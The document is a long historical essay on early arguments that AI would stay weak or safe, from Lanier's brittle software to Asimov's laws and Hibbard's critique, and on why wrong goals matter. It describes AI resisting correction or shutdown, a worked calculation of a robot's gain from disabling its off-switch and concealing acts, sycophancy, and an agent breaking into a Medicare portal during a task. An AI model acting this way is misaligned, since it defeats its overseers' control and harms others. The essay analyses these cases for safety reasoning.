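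The result supports plinth. Laboratory work requires practical skill that written answers don't easily supply. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, in its September 2026 system card, as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds, which concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. The trial also tested beginners, whereas the man in Joy's example was a molecular biologist, who would already have the manual skill and might need help only with the ideas.

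People in the AI industry have since proposed milder forms of relinquishment. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that governments should be able to block risky training, and that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when they can show adequate safeguards.

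Joy would recognise the appeal to engineers' consciences and the call for outside inspection. But he wanted people to give up some knowledge permanently, whereas these proposals would delay it or attach conditions. Amodei opposes a general pause. The employees' letter at least addresses Merkle's objection about other countries by calling for an international effort. Trei's suspicion survives in a commercial form. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control.

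Joy expected the dangerous technologies to need no large facilities, which would have made inspection almost impossible. His successors have an easier task in this respect, because training the most capable AI models requires enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. But inspecting data centres no longer helps once a developer publishes a finished model, because anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and run it. Joy had made the same point by contrasting uranium, which has to be mined, with ideas, which people can copy freely.

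## Why many programmers thought bad software would hold machines back

In his essay, Bill Joy named Jaron Lanier among the people who disagreed with him. Lanier thought software was too bad to produce the machines Joy feared, and programmers repeated versions of his argument for more than a decade. They argued that programs break easily, improve far more slowly than the hardware they run on, and need people to keep them going, so a machine built from them could hardly design a better machine, let alone take over the world. Lanier found some comfort in how bad software was, whereas David Parnas, whose opinion of it was equally low, had concluded that nobody should trust it with missiles.

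### Lanier's reverse Moore's Law

Lanier founded an early virtual reality company and, according to Cave's *Artificial Stupidity*, coined the term "virtual reality". In the autumn of 2000, he used *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier 2000) to attack beliefs that he said many of his friends and colleagues held. The most dramatic was that computers would become the masters of matter and life in about 2020. He thought these people had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones.

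Before computers can design their own successors, someone has to write a program that starts the process, and Lanier saw "absolutely no evidence" that people could. Many of his colleagues relied instead on Moore's Law, the trend of computing power at a given price doubling about every year and a half. At that rate, computers become a million times as fast in thirty years. Lanier accepted the forecast for hardware but saw no sign that software was keeping up. In 2000 investors were excited about Linux, which he considered a renamed version of the Unix he had hated in the 1970s. He described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up whatever new hardware provides.

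His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search them. It took an hour in about 1990, but ten years later, on a far faster laptop, it had to run overnight. One cause is that the work often grows faster than the data. If it grows with the square of the data, for instance, a laptop with ten times the files and ten times the speed needs ten times as long. Disks had also grown faster than the connections to them, so data arrived too slowly. Large programs also contain old code that does not quite fit the rest, and programmers rushing to release the next version take shortcuts that make later changes harder.

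Lanier called the underlying problem brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends". A bridge with one loose bolt usually stays up, but one wrong character can stop a program. Programmers therefore hesitate to change old code that other programs depend on. Lanier was still making this point in his 2006 Cato Unbound essay, *The Gory Antigora*.

Lanier could not say whether software was bad because people were bad at writing it or because large programs are inherently unmanageable. His argument depends heavily on the answer, because a machine that programs better than people would solve the first problem but would still face the second. His only support for the second possibility was a comparison from biology. Germs quickly evolve resistance to drugs, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network (a program that learns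 from examples) growing on a Linux machine until it could rewrite its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known example, the parts of a system that can change fast cannot change very much.

He imagined a future in which hardware kept improving, software stayed mediocre and almost everyone had a job keeping computers running, on "a planet of helpdesks". If intelligent robots did rise up, he thought, a Windows crash would probably save humanity, and the robots would stay around begging people to reboot them. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, made a similar joke in *The Singularity Is Far*, predicting that any singularity would have frequent outages and terrible customer service.

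Lanier also answered Joy's fear of engineered plagues. He argued that designing a disease to order would require software that could predict how a genetic change affects a living body, and that nanotechnology would need equally good software to control matter. If software stayed bad, both would remain slow and expensive. He therefore called the most annoying features of computers "the best insurance our species has for long term survival". He still feared that if a treatment that nearly abolished death were possible but expensive, the very rich might become almost a separate species.

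Bad software protects people only from dangers that require software to work. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and Knight Capital's trading program did harm because their software was bad. Bad software also helps attackers. In 1988, the Morris worm entered computers through errors in the programs they ran.

### Munroe's robot uprising

Twelve years later Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic *xkcd*, reached a similar conclusion about robots. His first job after college was working on robots at NASA. When a reader asked how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse, he answered in *Robot Apocalypse* that the revolution would end quickly because "Robots never, ever work right." Boing Boing recommended the piece that August in *Howto survive a robot uprising* (2012).

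Munroe imagined every existing machine turning against people, with no improvement in technology. Most experimental robots would fall over as they charged at the laboratory door. The few that got through would end up in nearby bathrooms, attacking paper towel dispensers. Phones could do little more than vibrate off a table onto someone's toes. Most cars would be parked and unable to detect where they were going. Munroe calculated that about ten million cars would be on the road when the uprising began, based on the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year at an average of about 30 miles an hour. Their drivers would be in real danger, but most could still steer. Military drones would be deadlier, until they ran out of fuel and missiles.

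Nuclear weapons were the exception in Munroe's story because, although a person has to turn the key, that person relies on information from computers, which could falsify it. Only some officers would ignore the order to launch, and the rest would obey it. Munroe's one reason for hope was that nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics, so machines that wanted to survive their own revolution would have good reason not to start a nuclear war.

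The piece is a joke and not a forecast, since it assumes that robots never improve. But the exception matters, because the clumsiness of robots protects people only from machines that need a body to do harm. A machine that could deceive the people at the controls would not need one, and Stuxnet had already fed false readings to the staff at Natanz.

### Szabo on specialised machines

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early designs for digital money, accepted that computers could help improve computers. In a 2011 blog post he pointed out that they had done so since the first compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into instructions a machine can run. Engineers had also used software for decades to design circuits. Computers had improved enormously as a result, but the improvement had never accelerated out of control.

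He added that growth that looks exponential always flattens out eventually. Even if a civilisation spread at the speed of light, the amount of matter it could reach would grow only as the cube of the elapsed time. One reader replied that the physical limits are so distant that computing power could double many more times before reaching them. The reader was right, so we can infer little from the existence of a limit about whether machines would become dangerous before reaching it.

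Szabo mainly objected to the idea of general intelligence. Computers had taken over human mental work piece by piece, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each program was very good at its own job and useless at anything else. He compared these programs to workers in a modern economy, where specialists produce far more than people who try to do everything. He thought specialised programs would easily beat any general AI in the market or in a war. He also argued from the theory of computation that a method able to learn about any environment needs time that grows exponentially with the environment's size, while a method that already assumes something about its task can be vastly faster.

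He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, score them, and vary the best ones to produce the next generation. Scoring a design requires simulating how it would perform, which is feasible for an electronic circuit but hopeless for a society. Szabo estimated that John Koza, one of the speakers on Joy's Stanford panel, had found about twenty useful inventions in twenty years of using these algorithms, mostly in electronics. A program that tried to evolve a better version of itself would do even worse, because it would have to run each version in full to find out how well it performed.

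Tim May, a former Intel employee and a founder of the cypherpunks list, doubted in the comments that even the hardware would keep improving. He wrote that Moore's Law had continued only because customers kept paying for it. A chip factory cost less than $20 million around 1970 and more than $5 billion by 2011, and the next generation might cost $20 billion. He didn't think consumers would buy enough games consoles to pay for that. He thought software was even further behind, and compared devoting one's life to the dangers of AI to founding a "Steam Age Institute" in 1800.

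Szabo did expect software that specialised in breaking into computers to become a serious threat long before any general AI, and he thought computer security was the only part of the subject worth studying. Security engineers would have agreed about the threat. But he was wrong to expect specialised programs to outperform general ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which found unknown flaws in every major operating system in 2026, is a general-purpose model. Szabo had also written that stores of human knowledge such as Wikipedia were nearly meaningless to a computer, but language models acquired most of their abilities from text of that kind. AI companies also became the customers that May could not imagine.

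### Stross on what people would pay for

In *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross (2011), a science fiction writer and former programmer, wrote that he could not prove a hard takeoff (an intelligence explosion that takes days or months) impossible, but he thought it unlikely. The usual route to superhuman AI passes through human-equivalent AI, and he saw little reason for anyone to build a machine with a mind like a person's.

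Stross argued that human intelligence grew out of the human body and survived because it helped our ancestors survive. He thought much of it would be useless to a machine's owner. A company that had spent a fortune on an AI would not want it to sleep for a third of the day, lose its temper or have plans of its own. Stross did not want a self-driving car that argued about the destination, a robot housekeeper that watched sport on television all day or, especially, an abandoned software project that sued him for maintenance.

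If an AI were conscious, switching it off might be murder, and developing one by trial and error might mean killing a great many conscious beings. Stross thought governments might therefore restrict such research, as they restrict research on human embryos.

Stross also described a design, suggested by the novelist Karl Schroeder, that would avoid both problems. The AI would have no sense of self apart from its owner and would treat the owner's needs as its own. It might endanger the owner by accident, but it would no more deliberately harm them than most people would shoot themselves in the head. Stross expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

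A commenter named Simon answered that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a humanlike AI the next day if they could, whatever the consequences. Another commenter suggested that some of the things people did want, such as a machine that understood language or drove a car, might require consciousness, but thought this increasingly unlikely because computers could already do half the things on the list without it. Early in 2014, the novelist and former Microsoft programmer Ramez Naam sided with Stross, writing in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that hardly anybody was working on strong AI because they had so little incentive.

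That was a reasonable description of the market at the time, but the market changed. Companies found that customers would pay for one system that could do many kinds of work, and pay more if it could work for hours without supervision. Stross was right that such a system does not need human moods or a wish for independence, but it can do damage without them. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026 was carrying out a research task, and nothing in the reports suggests that it had rebelled. Schroeder's design would not prevent that, because a machine devoted to its owner's needs might break into someone else's computer to meet them.

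### The cost of the next improvement

On Hacker News, billswift (2010) posted an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The first commenter found it strange that people were so certain a hard takeoff was even possible. The commenter wrote that designing things seems to get exponentially harder as they get more complicated, at least if some problems are much harder to solve than to check, as most computer scientists believe. Each new version of an AI would be slightly better at design but would face a much harder design problem, so its ability would level off or grow only logarithmically.

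In a 2012 thread another commenter called the singularity "a poorly constructed myth" based on the assumption that intelligence rises with processor speed. The commenter estimated that processors had become ten billion times as powerful since the 1970s, while speech recognition had hardly improved. The commenter also denied that a smarter designer necessarily makes a smarter machine, arguing that even if a person with an IQ of 102 built an AI with an IQ of 104, that AI might not be able to build one with an IQ of 106. Speech recognition improved sharply over the next few years as researchers trained neural networks on faster hardware, which made the remark about it look dated.

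The 2010 commenter's claim is easier to judge with some hypothetical numbers. Suppose a machine at level *n* does *n* units of design work a year, so a level-10 machine does ten times as much as a level-1 machine. If the step from level *n* to the next requires *c(n)* units of work, it takes *c(n)/n* years. The first step requires one unit and takes a year.

| Level reached | Every step costs the same | Cost rises in proportion to *n* | Cost doubles at every step |
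|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 1.8 years | 3 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 2.8 years | 9 years | 67 years |
| 20 | 3.5 years | 19 years | about 29,000 years |

If every step takes the same amount of work, ability grows exponentially, and the machine reaches level 1,000 in about seven and a half years. If the work rises in proportion to the level, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the machine's extra effort, and it keeps gaining one level a year. If the work doubles with each step, ability grows roughly as the logarithm of time and has almost stopped growing by about level 12. Up to level 4, however, the last two columns are nearly the same, so someone who watched only the first few improvements could not tell steady growth from growth that was about to stall.

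The speed of growth also depends on how much effort a better machine supplies. If each step doubled both the machine's effort and the effort needed for the next step, every step would still take one year. The commenter's premise that design gets exponentially harder would therefore show that growth is slow only if designers improve more slowly than design gets harder.

A LessWrong commenter made a related complaint in 2012, that people who theorised about AI without writing useful software reasoned as if computing power were infinite. In many design problems, each added part doubles the number of possibilities, and so the work of checking them all. Multiplying computing power by 100 billion therefore allows for only about 36 more parts. "Big number is not infinity," the commenter wrote, and this would still hold for an AI that used the energy of every star in the galaxy. The commenter thought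 theorists would lose their confidence after ten years of programming, because they would find out every day, when they ran their code, that they were wrong.

The same commenter objected to the theorists' picture of an AI that predicts the result of every possible action and chooses the best, because real agents take shortcuts. Someone who needs a friend to feed their pets, for example, works backwards from that goal. The friend will need a key to get in, so the next step is to go to a shop that copies keys. Another user replied that an agent that takes shortcuts is still trying to get as much of what it wants as it can.

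Those shortcuts also weaken the argument that design is too hard. Human engineers face the same enormous number of possibilities and still make progress because they almost never check them all.

### Yudkowsky on returns to self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2013), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to state the question precisely in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The reaction would have levelled off with an average below 1 and exploded with an average well above 1.

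Yudkowsky asked what the corresponding number was for an AI that uses each gain in ability to obtain the next. He considered three cases. In a "fizzle", the number is below 1, as the Hacker News commenter expected. For example, if an AI's total gain is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 6.908 units. Reinvesting those raises the total gain to 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. In a "combustion", the number is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. In an "explosion", the number is far above 1, and a single AI could get far ahead of everyone else.

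Yudkowsky then listed evidence on both sides. Chess gave the sceptics some support, since a program needs exponentially more computing power to gain playing strength at a steady rate. But better methods had achieved much more. By his figures, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, and used about a fifth of the computing power. Intel's research spending had grown exponentially, but the power of its chips had grown even faster. Human evolution had not slowed as exponential difficulty would predict either, because the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the one before it. On the sceptics' side, he suspected that science as a whole was producing exponentially more papers but only a constant amount of progress each year.

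People wrote the better chess programs and designed the better chips, and their brains stayed the same throughout, so none of this evidence involves a machine improving itself. Yudkowsky thought this strengthened the case for an explosion, since an AI could also improve the thing doing the research. He had once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computer speed continued at the same pace after computers had far overtaken people. If human engineers take 18 months to double the speed of computers, engineers who ran on those computers would take 18 months for the first doubling, then 9, then 4.5, and speeds would become infinite within three years. Yudkowsky did not believe the exact result, partly because experiments and factories take time however fast anyone thinks, but he thought faster researchers should produce faster progress.

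He concluded that no single law covered all his examples and that the right growth curve for AI was an open problem. The Hacker News commenter's view was still possible but no longer obvious, because progress had continued despite exponential difficulty in several of the best-documented cases.

Yudkowsky also recalled a debate with Lanier, who had argued that calling computers intelligent encourages people to behave more mechanically. In his manifesto, Lanier gave the example of people who borrow money they don't need so that a program will give them a better credit score. Yudkowsky asked whether Lanier would deny intelligence to a program whose descendants invented their own technology and flew to Alpha Centauri. Lanier had a good point about credit scores, but refusing to call a program intelligent does not limit what it can do.

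### Small chances of an enormous loss

Someone replied to the Hacker News sceptic in 2010 that if a hard takeoff might destroy humanity, even a low chance of one is worth reducing. Szabo heard the same argument a few months later and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt. He objected that nobody could distinguish a probability of 1% from a millionth of 1% in a matter so poorly understood. With seven billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 70 million deaths on average, and a millionth of 1% means 70. Szabo also noted that people can invent any number of disasters that the laws of physics allow, and nobody can pay to prevent them all.

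Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, looked in 2011 for a range of probabilities that a reasonable person could defend. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's forecast into three events. In A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. In B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves. In C, the result transforms the world beyond recognition. Since C requires B and B requires A,

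p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen thought that anyone who put the first two factors below 0.1 or above 0.9 was claiming to know more about intelligence than anybody did. For the third he allowed 0.2 to 0.9. Multiplying the three factors gives a range from 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500, to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. For a more moderate person he used 0.2 to 0.8 for the first two factors and 0.3 to 0.8 for the third, which gives about 1% to 50%. He concluded that people should either take the singularity seriously or have a deep and careful argument against it.

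One anonymous commenter pointed out that the result of Nielsen's method depends on how many steps a person chooses to count. Someone could insert another event between B and C, such as the new machines taking any interest in the physical world. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, because the two new factors must multiply to the old one. That is mathematically correct, but the commenter answered that someone who followed Nielsen's practice would give each new factor its own range of 0.2 to 0.9, for a combined range of 0.04 to 0.81. Without any new information about AI, the lowest overall result would then fall from one in 500 to one in 2,500.

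Another reader worried that people could use ignorance to justify giving any wild claim, such as a teapot in space, a non-negligible probability. Nielsen sensibly replied that people know a lot about the few spacecraft that have flown to Saturn, which gives them strong reasons to doubt that one left a teapot in orbit there. He thought sceptics had no comparable knowledge about intelligence. If he was right, neither Szabo nor anyone else could justify putting the chance at a millionth of 1%.

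Even Nielsen's highest figure is not the probability of a disaster, because a transformed world might be a good one. The standard argument for catastrophe also needs its other two steps, orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which concern a machine's goals. The programmers who relied on bad software disputed superhuman ability and the intelligence explosion, but mostly ignored goals. Stross came closest to addressing them with his machines that have no self. The others had little reason to consider them, since a machine that cannot get through a door does little harm whatever its goals. But if they were wrong about ability, they had no other reason to expect safety.

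### AI that does AI research

Lanier was right that hand-written software would stay brittle. But the AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which get most of their abilities from training on enormous amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They are statistical and can cope with misspelt words and vague requests, whereas Lanier had complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". They also improve with more computing power, so faster hardware did lead to more capable software.

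They can also carry out much longer pieces of work than the sceptics expected. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks behind its first estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR has since added longer ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

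Tenfold growth in a year is hard to reconcile with the claim that improvement would soon stall. It does not show that improvement is cheap, though, because AI companies have also spent far more each year on computing and research. Progress can stay fast even as each step costs more, provided spending keeps rising. Progress may also be faster in programming than in other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that this may not hold for tasks whose results are harder to check.

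In 2000 Lanier saw no evidence that people could write a program able to start designing its successors. AI now does some of the programming that this would take, but an intelligence explosion would also require AI to decide which research is worth doing. Benchmarks of AI's ability to do AI research mainly cover software engineering, so they give much less evidence about whether a model can think of good research ideas and choose between them. It is also unclear how much models with high scores speed up real research, because people still have to fit the models' output into their own work.

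## Wrong instructions carried out exactly

Some people worried about a program that follows its instructions exactly, whereas programmers who took comfort in bad software were thinking of programs that fail to do what people tell them. Someone gives a machine a goal and leaves out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. The omission hardly matters when the machine is too weak to get much done, but a capable machine finds an effective way to reach the goal as stated. Nothing in its instructions stops it from violating the missing conditions, which may be what people cared about most.

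Most programmers have seen a small version of this. A script that deletes every file older than thirty days can delete the only copy of someone's thesis while working correctly. This account is closer to the standard argument than the others, because the machine has a goal and becomes more dangerous as it gets better at reaching it.

### Asimov's laws

The usual first suggestion was to give the machine rules, and people chose Isaac Asimov's. The science fiction writer drew them up in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell. Under these rules, a robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the rule against harm. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two rules.

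Many readers took the laws for real engineering. Sawyer (1991), in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, wrote that readers of his novel *Golden Fleece* kept asking him about the laws because they believed the laws guided modern AI research. He told them this was not so. *The Importance of Issac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, a web page for a computing course, apparently from 1998, offered the laws as protection. Its writer allowed that a robot takeover might seem far-fetched, but took the idea of maliciously programmed robots seriously. The laws would give little protection against such robots, since a malicious programmer would leave them out. The Slashdot reader who trusted robot makers to build in safeguards had the same laws in mind.

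The roboticist Robin Murphy found in 2009 that people still took Asimov's laws seriously as a framework for discussing how humans and robots should interact. She and David Woods had just published an alternative set, and she reported in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009) that "the hate mail has started".

### Clarke's engineering review

Roger Clarke, an information technology consultant in Canberra, treated Asimov's stories as tests of a design. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, published in two issues of the magazine *IEEE Computer*, Clarke (1993) wrote that software developers knew the laws well enough for them to influence robotics, if only subconsciously. He wanted to know whether any set of rules could reliably control a real machine.

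Ordinary words caused the first problems. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar towards itself "firmly" bends the bar and ruins the controls, because it is much stronger than a person. Another robot can read minds and counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear, a fault that AI companies now call sycophancy. In a third story, household robots clear away the evidence at a murder scene because nobody thought to order them to leave it. Clarke added that a robot guard taking orders literally would be useless against a burglar who told it to wait.

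The rule against harm also requires judgement, because almost anything a robot does carries some risk to someone. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot knocks the breath out of a girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor. A robot can also break the rule without knowing it. One robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk, another serves the milk, and a man dies because neither robot knew enough to refuse. Two rules can also cancel each other out. A robot with a weak order to approach a dangerous place and a strong instinct to avoid it circles the place at the distance where the two balance.

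Clarke then tried to write down the extra rules that the stories took for granted. A robot must not act unless the laws govern its actions. It must not help build another robot that lacks them. It must do the job it was made for. Robots that work under other robots need rules about whom to obey. The list grew longer and more legalistic, and each addition brought new ambiguities. David Parnas had made the same complaint about rule-based AI. Clarke concluded that people could not reliably constrain robots with a set of rules.

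Clarke also doubted that anyone could correct the rules later. Decades of software maintenance suggested to him that changing an existing program to do something new was at least ten times as hard as writing a new one. A robot's values would mostly be implicit and scattered through its program, so an engineer could not change them by replacing one part. The alternative was to scrap the old robots, and Clarke expected them to resist because they were instructed to protect themselves. Under the original laws they should not resist for long, since obedience ranks above self-protection, and Clarke noted elsewhere in the article that a robot would have to let people dismantle it if they ordered it to. But some robots in Asimov's later novels have a stronger instinct for self-protection and question such orders.

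Clarke noticed in 1993 that a machine might resist being corrected, which is a large part of the standard argument for AI risk. But he traced the resistance to a rule that a designer had written, so a designer who agreed with him could delete the rule and feel safe. Omohundro and Bostrom later argued that almost any goal would give a capable machine a reason to resist correction.

His advice to his fellow engineers suited the computers of the day. He told them to leave a decision to people when nobody can reduce it to a known procedure, to settle in advance who is legally responsible for harm, and to rewrite their codes of ethics.

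### Friendly AI in *Wired* and on the mailing lists

The Singularity Institute also thought that a list of prohibitions would fail. In April 2001 it released guidelines for building Friendly AI. The journalist Declan McCullagh wrote about them in "Making HAL Your Pal" for *Wired*. He also sent part of Yudkowsky's response to Politech, his mailing list about politics and technology, and from there it reached the extropians.

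Responding to McCullagh in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) liked the title but thought McCullagh had written too much about him and too little about the idea. He wanted readers to judge the work rather than his youth or the fact that he had attended neither high school nor college. He said McCullagh had left out the central claim, that "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". He also justified the guidelines' length, 740 kilobytes, in terms a security engineer would have accepted. Any fool could design a system that worked as long as nothing went wrong, he wrote, and the guidelines were long because they dealt with what might go wrong.

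He was most exasperated that people got angry because the institute had no code, when it had said so openly and was asking for money to start writing some. Programmers had reason to be suspicious, since a design that nobody has run usually contains mistakes its author can't see. But Clarke had just shown how many faults a careful reader can find in a design that exists only in stories. And if the institute was right about the danger, the first working version might do the damage, so somebody had to look for the faults before anyone ran it.

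### Hibbard on definitions and owners

The most detailed early criticism came from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center. He counts as a technical practitioner because he had written widely used software for turning weather data into three-dimensional images. He is a borderline case, though, because he had also published a book about superintelligent machines in 2002 and later wrote research papers on the subject. By the end of the period he belongs with the AI theorists.

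In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) examined the guidelines as an engineering specification. They described how an AI should revise its own goals, but used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without an exact standard for any of them. Their definition of friendliness depended on detailed knowledge of most people's minds, which the AI could have only after it became superintelligent. Until then, it would learn from values chosen by its programmers, which the guidelines did not specify.

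Hibbard worried more about who would choose an AI's values. He wrote that the most powerful AI would run on a $5 billion computer owned by a rich organisation, not on a researcher's $5,000 computer. He expected companies to build machines that valued profit, and governments to build ones that valued political and military power. He thought the dangerous machines would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He wanted a public movement to push for regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development, and compared this to the rules that keep companies from selling dangerous cars and household chemicals.

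Yudkowsky answered within a day in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He admitted that the theory was incomplete, and said a finished version would have to describe everything in terms of physical objects, the information reaching the AI's senses and computations it knew how to perform. But he rejected the political argument. He said nobody knew how to make an AI hold any chosen set of values, so people who fought over the choice were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". In his view, people who believe that AIs simply do as they are told will think the important question is who gives the orders. He feared that someone would get the definitions wrong and build a machine that did something they had not expected. He saw no hope of forcing safety on unwilling developers, and said he could not write rules that would protect a project whose researchers did not already understand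 why the rules were needed.

The two dangers are compatible. The better people can control the machine, the more its owner matters, and if they can't control it at all, its owner hardly matters. By 2026 Hibbard had been right about ownership, since a few very rich companies train the most capable models on computers that cost billions of dollars, and enormous numbers of people talk to those models every week. The models usually do what people ask, which favours his emphasis, but they also do things their makers did not intend, which favours Yudkowsky's.

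Hibbard resumed the argument two years later in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He accepted that the institute's newer theory no longer relied on the undefined words, but complained that it still ignored politics. He expected the American government to take over the project of any small group that succeeded. As a precedent, he cited the government's attempt in 1977 to suppress work on an encryption device by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor.

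Hibbard proposed building an AI that recognises when people are happy or unhappy and learns to produce long-term happiness, giving more weight to unhappiness. The institute had objected that such a machine might cover the universe with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this assumed a superintelligence would be worse than an ordinary person at telling a human from a doll or drawing. He added that the institute's own plan required a machine that could recognise human screams.

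His reply is sound if the worry is that the machine would be confused, but a machine can tell a drawing from a happy person and still produce drawings. Suppose engineers build a program that judges happiness from pictures and gets 99% of ordinary photographs right, and they then use its judgement as the AI's measure of success. The AI looks for whatever scores highest, ordinary or not, and this may well be among the program's mistakes. A more intelligent AI would be better at finding those mistakes. Hibbard wanted the machine to go on interacting with humanity as it developed, which might let people correct its measure of happiness, but only if the machine accepted the corrections.

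### The Hacker News thread of December 2011

On 28 December 2011, a user named inetsee posted to Hacker News a LessWrong essay about reducing the risks of superintelligent AI. In the 40-comment discussion, *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), several people explained the problem of incomplete instructions to others who did not see one.

A 21-year-old started the argument by writing that he did not understand the fuss about "evil AI". Someone answered that the concern was indifference, not cruelty, and gave the example of old African elephants, which lose their last teeth and slowly starve because natural processes operate regardless of suffering. The 21-year-old replied that an independent AI would need a purpose, which people would supply, and that he couldn't see how that purpose could harm anyone "without severe negligence". He argued that people would build AI to serve them, and that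 it would have to understand them to be useful.

Another commenter imagined telling an AI to eliminate malaria. The AI carries out the instruction by incinerating every living thing on Earth. To prevent this, the commenter argued, a person would have to spell out a "ridiculous amount" of background about what is acceptable, and any simple list would probably miss something.

Another reply described the worry in programmers' terms, as a wish to eliminate "a certain class of bugs" from software that was becoming too complex for anyone to understand. If a person sends a robot for a glass of milk and there is none in the house, the robot should not rob the local grocery store and kill anyone in its way. The writer argued that listing forbidden acts would never be enough, and that people would need machines that either shared their values or answered questions and had no interest in the physical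 world.

Asimov's readers had expected a short list of rules to suffice, but Clarke showed in two long articles that it would not. This commenter made the same point with the example of an errand. The thread is weak evidence that programmers reached the idea independently, because a LessWrong essay had prompted it, several replies linked to Yudkowsky's writing, and the machine that only answers questions was already a standard proposal in that literature. Describing the problem as a class of bugs seems closer to the commenter's own trade.

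Other people in the thread objected to the whole enterprise. One called it "Rapture for nerds" and advised readers to keep their money. A more sympathetic critic valued the institute's theoretical work but thought it looked like a religion when it stacked one speculation on another and then asked for donations to save the world. He said that engineers and investors in Silicon Valley often checked that he wasn't one of "those singularity people". A defender replied that cosmology is hard to test too. The comparison was poor, because cosmologists can check their theories against the sky, while nobody in 2011 had a superintelligent machine to observe. The critic was right that the institute claimed more than anyone knew when it asked for donations. But the malaria example doesn't depend on that claim. It concerns what follows from an instruction, which a reader can check without believing in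 a singularity.

A similar discussion took place on Scott Aaronson's blog in May 2012, after a correspondent asked him whether a robot without empathy would be a psychopath. Aaronson answered that the word made no sense for a machine that had never been human. He borrowed Yudkowsky's example of an AI whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into paper clips. One reader suggested that Skynet, the military computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, was also following its instructions, which were to maximise security, and that people were a security risk because it could not count on their loyalty.

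The mathematician Timothy Gowers doubted that a highly intelligent paper clip maximiser could exist, because nothing would stop it from asking itself why it cared so much about paper clips. Aaronson suggested imagining that each paper clip gave the machine the equivalent of an orgasm, which most people never reason themselves out of wanting, however intelligent they are. Gowers replied that this made the machine's motives rather human. He was right, but the comparison still answered his objection, because it showed that an intelligent being can question a desire and keep it.

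### Whether a wrong goal is a bug

The comparison with bugs was a good way to explain the problem to programmers because it put the fault in the instructions rather than in malice. But programmers who notice a bug can stop the program, reproduce the failure, change the code and try again. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula does not hide the error or prevent anyone from correcting it.

Instrumental convergence implies that a capable machine with a wrong goal might do both. Suppose the robot's only goal is to fetch the milk, and there is a 30% chance that its owner will realise what it is about to do and switch it off. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it has a 70% chance of getting the milk. If it tries to disable the switch first, and such attempts work half the time, its chance rises to 85%. More generally, let *p* be the chance that the owner will use the switch and *q* the chance that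 the robot can disable it. Then

gain from trying to disable the switch = (1 − p(1 − q)) − (1 − p) = pq

The gain is positive whenever the owner might use the switch and the attempt might succeed, so the robot has a reason to try.

A programmer could add a penalty for touching the switch. If the penalty is greater than *pq*, the robot will leave the switch alone, but it can get much the same result by robbing the store while its owner is asleep, which lowers *p*. The programmer then also needs a rule against concealment, and is again listing forbidden acts.

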